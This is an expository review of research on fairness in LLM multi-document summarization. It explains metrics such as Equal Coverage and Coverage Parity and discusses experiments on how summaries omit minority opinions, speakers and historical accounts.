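To find out whose views are missing, an evaluator has to compare groups of documents. The older way of doing this is *proportional representation*, which *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) defines for groups of social media users. Applied to accounts, the rule is that for every account *k*:

share of the summary that comes from *k* = share of the documents that give *k*

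Under proportional representation, an account in 20% of the documents should get 20% of the summary. The same paper also describes equal representation, which gives every group the same amount of space, and states that it does not recommend one rule over the other.

The shares are easy to count in an extractive summary, because each sentence comes from one document. In an abstractive summary, a sentence may combine several documents, so a model has to estimate where the content came from. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) adapted the rule to such summaries and added a tolerance, so that a summary passes if every group gets at least a fraction τ of its proportional share. If τ is 0.8, an account in 20% of the documents needs only 16% of the summary.

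*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that proportional representation ignores repetition. In its example, two-thirds of the reviews of a product are positive and mostly mention the same two topics, while the negative third is spread evenly over four topics. A proportional summary has to repeat a positive topic to fill its quota, which leaves less room for the complaints. Collections of historical sources have the same problem when several newspapers copy one police bulletin.

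### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Li and colleagues propose *Equal Coverage*, which measures how much of the summary each document supports. They first use GPT-3.5 to split the summary into sentences with one fact each, then remove near-duplicates. An entailment model estimates *p*(*d*, *s*), the probability that document *d* supports sentence *s*. Because the model handles short passages best, they split each document into chunks of up to 100 words and use the highest probability among the chunks.

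The coverage of a document is its average over all the sentences in the summary:

*c*(*d*) = average of *p*(*d*, *s*) over all sentences *s*

Let *c*ₖ be the average coverage of the documents that give account *k*, let *c* be the average for all the documents, and let *K* be the number of accounts. Equal Coverage is the average distance between the two:

EC = (|*c* − *c*₁| + |*c* − *c*₂| + … + |*c* − *c*ₖ|) / *K*, with the last term for account *K*

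A score of zero means that, on average, the documents for each account support the same share of the summary. Higher scores indicate less fairness. Coverage here is narrower than in the usual sense. A 300-page report that supports every sentence of a summary has a coverage of 1, even if the summary leaves out nearly everything in the report.

Equal Coverage applies to one summary. *Coverage Parity* applies to many summaries by the same system and shows whether its errors tend to go the same way. For each document, the program subtracts the average coverage in its set, which gives *c*(*d*) − *c*. It then averages these differences over all the documents in the collection that have the same label. If *m*ₖ is that average for label *k*, then:

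CP = (|*m*₁| + |*m*₂| + … + |*m*ₖ|) / *K*, again with the last term for label *K*

Suppose an evaluator collects documents on many contested events and labels each one "dominant" or "minority". If coverage of the minority documents is 0.1 below average in half of the summaries and 0.1 above in the other half, the differences cancel out, so *m* is zero for both labels, provided the document sets are the same size. If it is 0.1 below average in every summary, *m* for the minority label is −0.1. Coverage Parity therefore comes closer than Equal Coverage to measuring whether a model regularly favors dominant accounts, and the sign of *m* gives the direction.

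### Ten documents with three accounts

An invented example shows how far these scores can differ. Ten documents describe one event. Seven give account A, two give B and one gives C. A five-sentence summary has three sentences that every A document supports, one that only the first B document supports, and one that only the second B document supports. The C document supports none of the sentences. For simplicity, all entailment probabilities are 0 or 1.

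| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of documents | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of summary sentences | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Average coverage | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Faithfulness is a perfect 5/5, although C is missing. By proportional representation, B looks overrepresented, because it has 40% of the sentences and only 20% of the documents. The average coverage of all ten documents is (7 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.46, so by that standard B, at 0.2, looks underrepresented. The Equal Coverage score is:

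EC = (|0.46 − 0.6| + |0.46 − 0.2| + |0.46 − 0|) / 3 = 0.86 / 3 ≈ 0.287

The scores give different results for B partly because its two documents make different points. Proportional representation counts both sentences toward B, but each B document supports only one of them. If both documents supported both sentences, B's coverage would rise to 0.4 and the overall average to 0.5, while the Equal Coverage score would fall to about 0.233.

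B would still be below average, because the ideal summary differs between the two measures. Under proportional representation, B gets a fifth of the summary because it has a fifth of the documents. Equal Coverage is best when a typical B document supports as much of the summary as a typical A document does. If the documents for each account agree among themselves and the accounts share no content, the ideal summary has the same number of sentences for A, B and C, even though A has seven times as many documents as C.

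That could keep copies of the official version from crowding out a well-founded minority account. It could also produce false balance. If C were the British government's abandoned count of 294 dead at Amritsar, a summary would score best on Equal Coverage by giving that count as much space as the figures that replaced it.

Another weakness of Equal Coverage is that a summary can get a perfect score of zero by avoiding the dispute. If it contains only facts on which all ten documents agree, such as the date and the place, every document supports every sentence, so there are no differences to measure. A summary that no document supports would also score zero. A faithfulness score would catch the unsupported summary, but not the one that avoids the dispute.

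### Does Equal Coverage match human judgment?

Li and colleagues compared their measure, Equal Coverage, with human ratings on Amazon product reviews. Each case had eight short reviews, each either positive or negative, and a summary by GPT-3.5. They chose 25 cases at random from those where Equal Coverage and proportional representation disagreed, and three crowdworkers rated each summary as fair, leaning negative or leaning positive. The ratings agreed more with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with proportional representation in 8. Agreement among raters was moderate (kappa = 0.42).

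The difference was significant in their statistical test, but 25 cases is a small sample, and a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 about one time in nine. The instructions matter more than the sample size. Raters had to work out what percentage of the distinct positive opinions and of the distinct negative opinions the summary mentioned, and call it fair if the percentages were about equal. Raters who follow that rule will tend to side with a measure that ignores repetition. The result therefore shows that Equal Coverage roughly matches its designers' definition of fairness, but not that readers would choose that definition themselves.

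Coverage Parity picked the same overrepresented sentiment as the human raters in 95% of 5,000 random groups of cases. An older measure based on proportional representation matched the raters in 5%. The groups were resampled from the rated cases, so the 5,000 comparisons don't add new human ratings.

Product reviews were chosen because eight short ones are quick to read, and untrained people can tell praise from complaint more easily than left-wing views from right-wing ones. Judging whether a summary was fair to both Hunter reports would take a rater far more time and knowledge.

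### Results for thirteen models

Li and colleagues used both measures on thirteen models from the GPT, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Claude families. All date from 2024 or earlier, so their rankings are only of historical interest. The models wrote summaries of 50 or 100 words for 300 sets of documents from each of five collections. For comparison, the researchers also made summaries by picking sentences at random.

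| Collection and labels | EC, random sentences | EC, thirteen models | Most overrepresented label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, by sentiment | 0.062 | 0.068–0.088 | Negative, in all 13 |
| Tweets, by ideology | 0.028 | 0.043–0.048 | Left, in all 13 |
| News, by ideology | 0.078 | 0.078–0.127 | Right in 10, center in 3 |
| Tweets, by stance | 0.013 | 0.025–0.034 | Support, in all 13 |
| News, by stance | 0.018 | 0.112–0.142 | Against, in all 13 |

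Random sentences scored as well as or better than every model in every collection. One reason is that random selection doesn't favor either side. Another is probably that a sentence copied from one document rarely has support in the others, so coverage is low for all the labels and differs little between them. A low Equal Coverage score therefore doesn't show that a summary is good.

The models favored the left in tweets and mostly the right in news. They also favored supporters of a claim in tweets and its opponents in news. These results don't point to a fixed political leaning, and they can't be used to predict which side of a historical dispute a model would favor.

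The product reviews provide the result most relevant to minority accounts. Li and colleagues grouped the sets of reviews by majority sentiment. All six models in this analysis underrepresented positive reviews in mostly negative sets, and all but GPT-3.5 underrepresented negative reviews in mostly positive sets. Because of this tendency to favor the majority, Coverage Parity can mislead if one label dominates more sets than another. The researchers corrected for this by balancing the sets, and anyone who applied the measure to history would have to do something similar.

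The top-scoring model depended on the measure. Gemma 2 27B had the best overall Equal Coverage score, Llama 2 70B the best Coverage Parity, and GPT-3.5 the best proportional representation. Claude 3 Sonnet, which the paper's abstract names as the fairest, ranks first only if one averages the overall Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity scores. For individual summaries, the correlation between proportional representation and Equal Coverage was mostly close to zero and never above 0.32, so the two measure different things. When the researchers asked five of the models for a "fair" summary without defining the word, Equal Coverage improved more than proportional representation in 12 of 25 comparisons, which doesn't favor either measure.

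Three of the same researchers have since used the measures to train models. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) tuned three small models to prefer summaries with better Equal Coverage scores. Both scores improved, as expected after training on them. As a more independent check, human raters compared 30 pairs of summaries of product reviews. They judged the new method's summary fairer in 18 pairs and a standard tuning method's summary fairer in 9.

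### Accounts that score well and still lose

With an entailment model, an account gets credit for any sentence its documents support, even if the sentence contains little of the account. Suppose the summary in the ten-document example had two sentences, one giving account A in full and the other reading "Some dispute this." If the entailment model classifies the second sentence as supported by the B and C documents but not by the A documents, every document has a coverage of 0.5 and Equal Coverage is zero, a perfect score. Neither B nor C survives, though, because a reader would learn nothing about the content of either account.

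Scoring can also miss the loss of attribution. When Li and colleagues split a summary into simple sentences, they tell GPT-3.5 to remove reported speech such as "documents say". Their sample output keeps "Pro-choice advocates argue", so this step doesn't remove every speaker, but it does discard some information about who said what. For the collection of news articles labeled by stance, they also told the models not to name their sources. This is reasonable for matching content, but in a dispute over judgments, the score would be the same whether or not the summary identified who made each one.

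None of these formulas depends on sentence order, because they all count or average. An account in the opening sentence gets the same credit as one in a final clause beginning with "however", even though a user who reads only the first lines will miss the latter.

Loaded wording is harder to classify. If a summary calls the Amritsar shooting a "riot", an entailment model might treat the word as a paraphrase of "disturbance" and find support in every document, or it might find support only in the official ones. In the second case, Equal Coverage would register a tilt toward the official documents. Scores based on similarity of meaning have a related weakness, because opinion summaries can be similar in meaning overall and still suppress minority views, according to earlier work cited in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*.

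Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, had six political science students judge some of these qualities directly in one-sentence summaries of left-wing and right-wing opinion pieces. Among other things, the students rated whether a summary got the strength of a view right ("praises" is stronger than "supports") and whether it showed how far the documents agreed with one another. These ratings could detect when a summary softens an accusation or implies a false consensus.

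The researchers also tried to automate three of the ratings, including the one for strength, but the automatic versions had almost no correlation with the students' judgments (−0.10 to 0.09). They didn't try to automate the agreement rating. Two standard faithfulness scores, one of them AlignScore, were higher for most models' right-wing summaries, while two model-based coverage scores were higher for left-wing ones. Simple word counts showed few such differences, so Deas and McKeown suspected political bias in the scoring models. Equal Coverage also depends on an entailment model, and bias in that model could make a fair summary look unfair or an unfair one look fair.

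### Who labels the accounts?

Equal Coverage needs a label for every document. Star ratings supply the labels for product reviews, and the news and tweet collections came with labels for ideology or stance. Historical sources don't come with labels, and many don't fit under a single one. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026) combines the French parliamentary debates of 1887 with reports from a monarchist newspaper and a socialist one. Each newspaper could take one political label, but a debate transcript contains speeches from both sides, so it would need a separate label for every speaker and perhaps for every question at issue. The volumes of the Hunter inquiry have the same problem because they contain both a majority and a minority report.

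The evaluator also has to decide which documents count as separate. Suppose six of the seven A documents in the invented example are reprints of the seventh. Removing the reprints leaves four documents, and the shares become 25% for A, 50% for B and 25% for C. B's 40% of the sentences is now too little under proportional representation, although the summary hasn't changed. The Equal Coverage score improves from 0.287 to about 0.217. Readers can't interpret either score unless the evaluator explains how they handled copies.

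Evaluators also can't rely on an existing account as the answer key. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. An encyclopedia article on a massacre could easily have gaps too, and a summary that repeated them would still get full marks. Letting a model decide what is important is also unreliable unless it has clear criteria. Two leading models that graded the importance of the same clinical details without a rubric barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.18), while a different pair with a written rubric reached 0.66. For the same reason, historians who label accounts should probably write down their criteria and publish them with the scores.

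### Long and old documents

Even with good labels, a score is only as reliable as the entailment model behind it, and historical documents are difficult for these models. The 1887 debates include documents of more than 60,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while even the news articles in Li and colleagues' collections averaged less than 450 words. With the 100-word chunks that Li and colleagues preferred, the entailment model found a source for 88% of GPT-3.5's summary sentences and 79% of Llama 2 7B's. With 400-word chunks, this fell to 72% and 64%. However, a sentence that sums up evidence from across a whole report may have no single 100-word passage to support it.

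*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) found that, for legal judgments and science fiction stories, six faithfulness scores were generally lower for broad statements whose evidence was spread over the document. If this holds for history, the charge that martial law in Punjab was a system of terror would be harder to match to its source than the number of rounds fired. Summaries would then seem to lose more of the disputes over judgment than of the disputes over fact, simply because the scoring is worse at finding them.

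The scores also changed when GPT-4o reworded the summaries in ways meant to preserve their content. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, but like several others it had trouble with negations that were logically equivalent to the original. Even before rewording, MiniCheck gave expert-written summaries of the stories very low averages, from 0.11 to 0.19 out of 1 depending on how much surrounding text it received, while another score, UniEval, gave them 0.67 to 0.70. Mujahid and colleagues had no human ratings of these summaries to show which score was more accurate, but the experts are unlikely to have got most of the plot wrong. A faithfulness score of 0.2 for a summary of a long historical report may therefore reflect the scoring method more than the quality of the summary.

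The choice of entailment model can also change how the tested systems rank. Li and colleagues repeated their calculations with three entailment models. For news grouped by ideology, the Equal Coverage rankings were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.9. For Coverage Parity on political tweets, two of the three correlations were about zero, so the entailment model largely determined which system looked fairest. The researchers say they could not check the accuracy of the entailment models on reviews or tweets because no suitable test data existed.

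Old language adds to the uncertainty. Zhang, Ouni and Eger (2023), in *Cross-lingual Cross-temporal Summarization*, avoided scores that compare a summary directly with its source because their historical stories and plays were so much longer than the summaries. More recent evidence is mixed and indirect. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label emotion and irony in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. The model's labels often differed from a careful human reader's, and the paper used close reading to trace the errors to historical context, the structure of the texts and the rhetoric of the period. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) found that models have trouble predicting seventeenth-century Italian but largely preserve its meaning.

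Neither experiment tested entailment. If old spelling and rhetoric cause an entailment model to miss support, the errors may affect some accounts more than others. An official report in formal modern prose would be easier to match than a villager's testimony in dialect, and the testimony could then count as missing from a summary that included it.

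## Experiments in which the mix of opinions is known

Researchers can avoid most of the obstacles to scoring historical summaries by collecting the documents themselves. They can ask several hundred people the same question and give a model every answer to summarize. The texts are short and modern, and the researchers know exactly what the model received. Opinion experiments therefore provide the clearest evidence on unequal omission.

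The experiments are about public opinion and debate, not history. Nobody can prove an opinion about tipping wrong the way historians can show that a death toll is too low. Survey participants also answer independently, whereas historical sources often copy one another. The results probably apply better to disputes of judgment, such as whether martial law in Punjab was justified, than to disputes of fact.

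### Ten questions and 3,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from people in the United States. The researchers put each of ten questions to a different group of 300 people. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as how people would change the tipping system.

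Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, then wrote 750 summaries from subsets of these opinions, and 4,500 new participants rated them, with six people rating each summary. Each participant first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion (which the paper calls representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

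Scoring every summary against every opinion would take far more ratings than people could supply, so the researchers used 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge. Given the question, one opinion and a summary, it predicts the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They used it to test 18 models on sets of 10 to 300 opinions. They prompted the models for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't mention minority views.

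The models' average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose as the sets grew to about 100 opinions and then leveled off. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking matters less now than the weaknesses the models shared.

### Two ways to be in the minority

For the study of minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives.

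The paper defined a minority in two ways. The first definition counted participants who said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. The second used a program that converted each opinion into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers, and grouped the opinions by stance for tariffs and by topic for AI. Within each group, the program flagged the opinions that were most isolated from their neighbors. For tariffs, it flagged the most isolated tenth of each stance group, or 108 opinions in all.

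Under both definitions, minority opinions usually had lower representativeness scores than the rest:

| Question | Gap, self-reported minority | Gap, unusual by text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| How AI changed your life | about 0.02 | 0.04 |

The gap of 0.08 is the largest for any model, whereas the figures for unusual opinions are averages. As a control, the researchers chose opinions at random, in the same proportion as the unusual ones, and compared them with the rest. That gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. They also looked for unusual opinions in all ten original sets of 300 opinions and found an average gap of about 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups.

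The two definitions identified mostly different people. In each set, fewer than 10% of the people who met either definition met both. The paper's overlap figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people who wrote about tariffs met both, compared with about 12 expected by chance. People who feel outnumbered are therefore only slightly more likely than others to write something unusual. One person who claimed a minority opinion on tariffs wrote that it was too early to tell, which is a common view. Another, who didn't claim to be in a minority, made the unusual argument that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race.

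Neither group matches what a historian would call a minority account. The program looked for unusual opinions within each stance, so it mostly found rare arguments for common positions. Self-reports depend on what people imagine the rest of the country thinks. The people who expected tariffs to help and those who expected them to hurt would be the closest equivalent to two rival accounts, but neither definition compares them.

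The design meets one of the conditions for a fair test of unequal omission. Both groups' opinions went into the same summary, so its length can't explain the gap. But differences in relevance can explain at least part of it. For example, any competent summarizer would leave out one of the flagged opinions on AI, which came from someone who used it to ferment kombucha.

### Could the judge have produced the gap?

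These gaps are differences between a model judge's scores, so they depend on how good the judge is. General-purpose language models did poorly at the raters' task. Their correlations with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, except that GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness after seeing five rated examples. DeliberationJudge's correlations averaged about 0.48 across the four qualities and were 0.47 to 0.50 on representativeness, depending on the type of correlation. Its scores therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in how well people felt a summary reflected their views.

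Some of the rest may be unpredictable, because people differ in how generously they rate. Each opinion had only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured. On two questions outside the original ten, the judge's correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20. The minority study used questions that the judge had trained on, but for questions about a massacre or a famine, the correlation would probably be closer to 0.20, or even lower.

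The judge also ranked the five models whose summaries people had rated. Its ranking for representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. With only five models, a random ranking would do at least that well about one time in six.

A moderately accurate judge can still measure an average gap well if its errors are the same for both groups, but they may not be. DeliberationJudge learned from raters whose own opinions were not among those the model had summarized. A rater with an unusual opinion would often not find it in the summary and would correctly give a low rating. A judge trained on thousands of such ratings could learn to give unusual opinions low scores even when the summary includes them. It could also learn to score hesitant opinions low, and these were common in the self-reported minority.

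In symbols, suppose the judge's score for an opinion is *c* + *b*, where *c* is how well the summary covers the opinion and *b* is the judge's reaction to the way the opinion is written. The gap between common and minority opinions is then:

gap = (*c* for common − *c* for minority) + (*b* for common − *b* for minority)

Two random groups have about the same average *c* and average *b*, so their gap will be close to zero whichever term is responsible for the minority gap. The random control therefore shows that the minority gap isn't an accident of group size, but not that the summaries caused it.

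The results for individual models add to the doubt. Across the ten questions, the average gap for each of the 18 models was between 0.031 and 0.040. It would be surprising if a model with 0.6 billion parameters and GPT-5 neglected unusual opinions to almost exactly the same degree, but not if much of the gap came from the judge they shared. (They might also all favor common opinions equally, since they had the same prompt and similar training.)

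A better control would keep the opinion fixed and change the summary. Researchers could add a sentence that clearly states a minority opinion, then score that opinion again. If its score rose to the level of the common opinions, the judge could detect it, and the original gap would reflect a real omission. If the score hardly moved, the gap would come from the judge's failure to detect the opinion. The test would be quick, since the judge takes about 0.03 seconds per score.

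Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that some of the gap is real, partly because Li and colleagues used a different scoring method and found a similar tilt toward the majority in product reviews. How much of the gap is real remains unknown.

### Canada's consultation on AI

An audit of a real consultation gives some idea of which texts tend to score badly. Canada's government asked the public about its AI strategy and used language models, with human review, to sort the answers before drafting official summaries. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of these summaries, each six sentences long, with the 5,253 responses behind them. It scored each response by its text similarity to the closest sentence in the summary.

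Short responses and responses unlike the rest of their topic group scored lower than others, while hedged responses scored slightly higher. These results support the worry about unusual opinions more than the worry about hesitant ones. However, Mahajan's score is much simpler than DeliberationJudge, and the two could score the same text differently.

In the audit's main findings, participants scored an average of 9.1% lower with the official summary on education, and 8.0% lower with the one on trust, than with six randomly chosen responses in place of the summary. Mahajan counted 16.9% and 15.3% of participants, respectively, as excluded. The rates were much higher in groups that criticized AI, up to 88.1% among 193 people who distrusted the technology and its oversight.

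The overall exclusion rates mean little, because Mahajan defined exclusion as a score more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of scores are that low, however good the summary is. The random comparison is also somewhat unfair, since one member of the public usually sounds more like another than like a government report.

The differences between groups are more informative, but they don't depend simply on whether a group was critical or supportive. A group skeptical of AI in education had an exclusion rate of 0.7%, while one that wanted trust built through transparency and regulation had a rate of 50.2%. One of the six sentences in the trust summary also reported strong skepticism. Mahajan acknowledges that the score can't distinguish an omitted view from one that the summary covers in general terms, and treats a low score as a reason to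 investigate.

### Which speakers drop out of a debate

Comments in a consultation are usually anonymous, but readers of a parliamentary summary need to know who took which position. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* tested whether summaries written by language models convey this, using 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

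The researchers traced content to speakers by giving another model, Qwen3, a finished summary and a speaker's name, and having it write out what the summary attributed to that person. They compared this reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The summary has omitted something if much of the speech is missing from the reconstruction, and it has invented or misattributed anything in the reconstruction that the speaker never said.

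The paper illustrates the method with a dispute over office snacks, in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. Swapping John's and Paul's positions lowers an ordinary BERTScore for the whole summary only from 0.79 to 0.72, but it lowers the speaker-by-speaker score from 0.77 to 0.50. An accurate paraphrase gets only 0.56, however, so the method still penalizes rewording almost as heavily as a reversal. Three experts judged 96% of 30 reconstructions accurate and complete, which supports the tracing step but not the use of BERTScore afterward.

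A speaker's place in the debate had a large effect on the score. The next table shows scores predicted from the study's regression results for speakers at the start, middle and end. "Direct" means the model summarized the whole debate at once. "Two-level" is a form of hierarchical summarizing in which the model first summarizes each speech under fixed headings, such as position, argument and proposal. It then combines the summaries from all the speeches under each heading and writes the final summary from those.

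| Model | Direct: start, middle, end | Two-level: start, middle, end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

When summarizing directly, the Claude models favored early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 had the smallest bias. The two-level method improved coverage of the middle speakers for all five models, but the Claude models and GPT-5 became more even partly by covering the first speakers less well. Phi-4's coverage also became more even but was still not good. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias.

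Two other differences remained after the change of method. Speakers of languages with less text online scored lower, even when the models worked from official English translations. Some of this gap may come from the translations or the scoring, because the researchers compared each reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and the multilingual scoring model is weaker in some languages. Left-of-center parties also did better than others in the Claude summaries, and in Phi-4's once hierarchical summarizing had reduced the effect of speaking order. Their advantage came mainly from fuller coverage of their speeches rather than fewer misattributions.

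These comparisons show that a summary can omit a speaker for reasons unrelated to the merits or popularity of the speech, though none of them compares a majority position with a minority one. If someone gives a model a folder of testimonies on a contested event, the summary could leave out an account because of where it falls in the folder. Rerunning the summary with the documents in a different order would be a simple check.

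DeliberationBank tested for the same effect in lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent pattern in the two models it tested. The results are compatible because, when hundreds of people make similar comments, a model could skip the middle of the list and still cover most of what was there, and the judge would not detect the omission. If a model skips a named speaker, no other speaker can substitute for them. The same is true of a historical account that appears in a single document, while one that appears in dozens is closer to the comments.

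### Are people any fairer?

Neither DeliberationBank nor the parliamentary study compares the models' summaries with human ones, so they can't show whether a person would have done better. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) was an early attempt to find out. It tested nine models, all now long out of date, and counted a summary as unfair if any group received less than 80% of its proportional share. By this standard, about three-quarters of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair.

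The researchers also scored 100 human-written summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews from an earlier dataset. They used three ways of matching a summary's content to the reviews:

| Share of summaries counted as unfair | Amazon: human, GPT-3.5 | Yelp: human, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 95%, 68% | 68%, 21% |
| Matching by BERTScore | 95%, 77% | 53%, 36% |
| Matching by BARTScore | 92%, 93% | 56%, 64% |

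Human-written summaries were clearly unfair by this definition, but whether they were less fair than GPT-3.5's depends on the matching method. The human summaries did worse in the first two rows and slightly better in the third. BARTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how well one text follows from another, is the method the researchers checked against human counts, with a correlation of about 0.91 on a set of tweets. Even by that method, the human summaries of Yelp reviews had larger average shortfalls than GPT-3.5's.

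The standard is also very strict for Amazon, where the groups are the five star ratings. If only one of eight equally long reviews gives two stars, at least 10% of the summary must reflect that review. A person summarizing chair reviews in a few sentences is unlikely to aim for that, so the result doesn't show that people are careless with minority views when they try to preserve them.

In public deliberations, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator chooses which to ask. A more recent study, *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025), compares the moderators' choices in 12 sessions with questions that GPT-4o wrote to summarize all the proposals. It tests whether every group of at least 1/*k* of the participants with a shared interest has a question that reflects it, where *k* is the number of questions the panel answers. With 57 participants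 and eight questions, such a group needs at least eight people.

The moderators' questions failed this test in six of the 12 sessions. GPT-4o's average score was better than the moderators' in ten sessions, though only negligibly in two of them. It still missed the threshold in three sessions. De and colleagues infer what participants wanted from the similarity between questions, which may favor a model that merges several proposals into one broad question. The test also doesn't protect groups smaller than 1/*k*, so a model could pass it and drop every such group.

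*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements of common ground for small groups. The system writes many candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks the winner of a simulated election. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. The revised versions, written after participants had criticized the drafts, gave minority views more weight than their share of the group.

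The Habermas Machine shows that language models don't inevitably neglect minorities, but its designers trained it for this task and gave every participant a simulated vote. A model asked for an ordinary summary has no such voting step and may not have been trained to represent minorities. Everyone in a group might endorse a statement of common ground that leaves out their main disagreement, but a summary of a contested event that left it out would falsely suggest consensus.

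### How large are the gaps?

The gaps in DeliberationBank look small, but so does the whole range of scores. The researchers fitted ratings from two tasks onto a common scale from −1 to 7 and then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so one point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125. A gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 of a point, and a gap of 0.08 about 0.6. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.072 in overall score, so having an unusual opinion lowered ratings by about half as much as having the weakest model write the summary instead of the strongest, although the overall score also includes the three other qualities.

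The true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. A judge that predicts ratings only moderately well tends to predict values close to the average, which would shrink the measured gap. If the judge also marks down unusual wording, that would widen the measured gap.

An average gap also doesn't directly show how many opinions are missing. Suppose that an opinion scores 0.7 when the summary includes it and 0.3 when it doesn't. A gap of 0.04 would then mean that minority opinions survive 10 percentage points less often than common ones, and a gap of 0.08 would mean 20 points. But the same gaps could arise if every minority opinion survived in a slightly vaguer form. The difference may not matter much for a consultation with hundreds of overlapping comments, but it matters for a contested event with three accounts, where one could be either vague or missing. An audit should therefore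 report how many accounts survive as well as an average score.

Some gap between the majority and the minority may even be appropriate. *WARP* (2026), which studies answers that models build from collections of opinions, includes one version of its judge's instructions that classifies giving a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority as misleading. Readers should learn how common each view is. A summary that conveys this will spend more words on the majority, and the average member of the majority will probably find more of their own opinion in it.

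That standard makes sense for a consultation, where each response represents one person, but historical documents don't represent people so evenly. A proportional summary of Guatemala's newspapers from 1982 would still contain almost nothing about the thousands of people killed in the countryside.

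## Experiments that combine conflicting accounts of one event

A model that summarizes a contested event usually has a few long texts whose writers disagree, which is a different problem from summarizing hundreds of short opinions. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, the closest test so far, Creanga and colleagues treated Wikipedia's language editions as national traditions and had a model combine two conflicting ones. Other researchers have run larger experiments on news stories and public debates, which apply less directly to history but help explain why summaries leave out some accounts.

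### Sources that hardly overlap

Creanga and colleagues first measured how much the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada differed. They collected 119 citations, and only 2 of the sources appeared in more than one edition. They then used Gemini 3.0 Pro to classify, from the text around each citation, whether it supported the Romanian version of the battle as a heroic defense or the rival version in the Hungarian article, a treacherous trap. The Romanian version was supported by 91% of citations in the Romanian article, 32% in the English one and 23% in the Hungarian one.

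Two human annotators who saw the same extracts mostly agreed with the model (kappa 0.75 to 0.85), but they were native speakers, and the paper acknowledges that they might share the national biases it measures. The overlap could also be small without any dispute, because Romanian editors naturally cite books in Romanian. Without a similar count for an uncontested event, it is unclear how much of the separation comes from the dispute. Either way, a model given only the Romanian article gets almost none of the evidence that Hungarian readers see.

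The date an article is downloaded also affects what a model receives. The researchers had a model score 29 versions, dated from 2005 to 2024, of articles on two other events. One event was the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia, which the USSR took from Romania in 1940. The Romanian articles mentioned Soviet deportations throughout the period, while the Russian ones barely mentioned them before 2024 and did so only slightly that year.

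### Four ways to ask for a summary

Creanga and colleagues ran their experiment on the Night Attack at Târgoviște in 1462, when Vlad the Impaler's Wallachian forces attacked the army of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. A model extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles and paired those that conflicted. For example, one article might call the attack a victory and the other a failed assassination. The model then wrote summaries from the conflicting claims under four prompts, and a separate model scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

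| Prompt | What it asked for | Neutrality | Conflict preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A summary of the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | A diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Academic | The writing of a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | Both versions, with attribution and no attempt to resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

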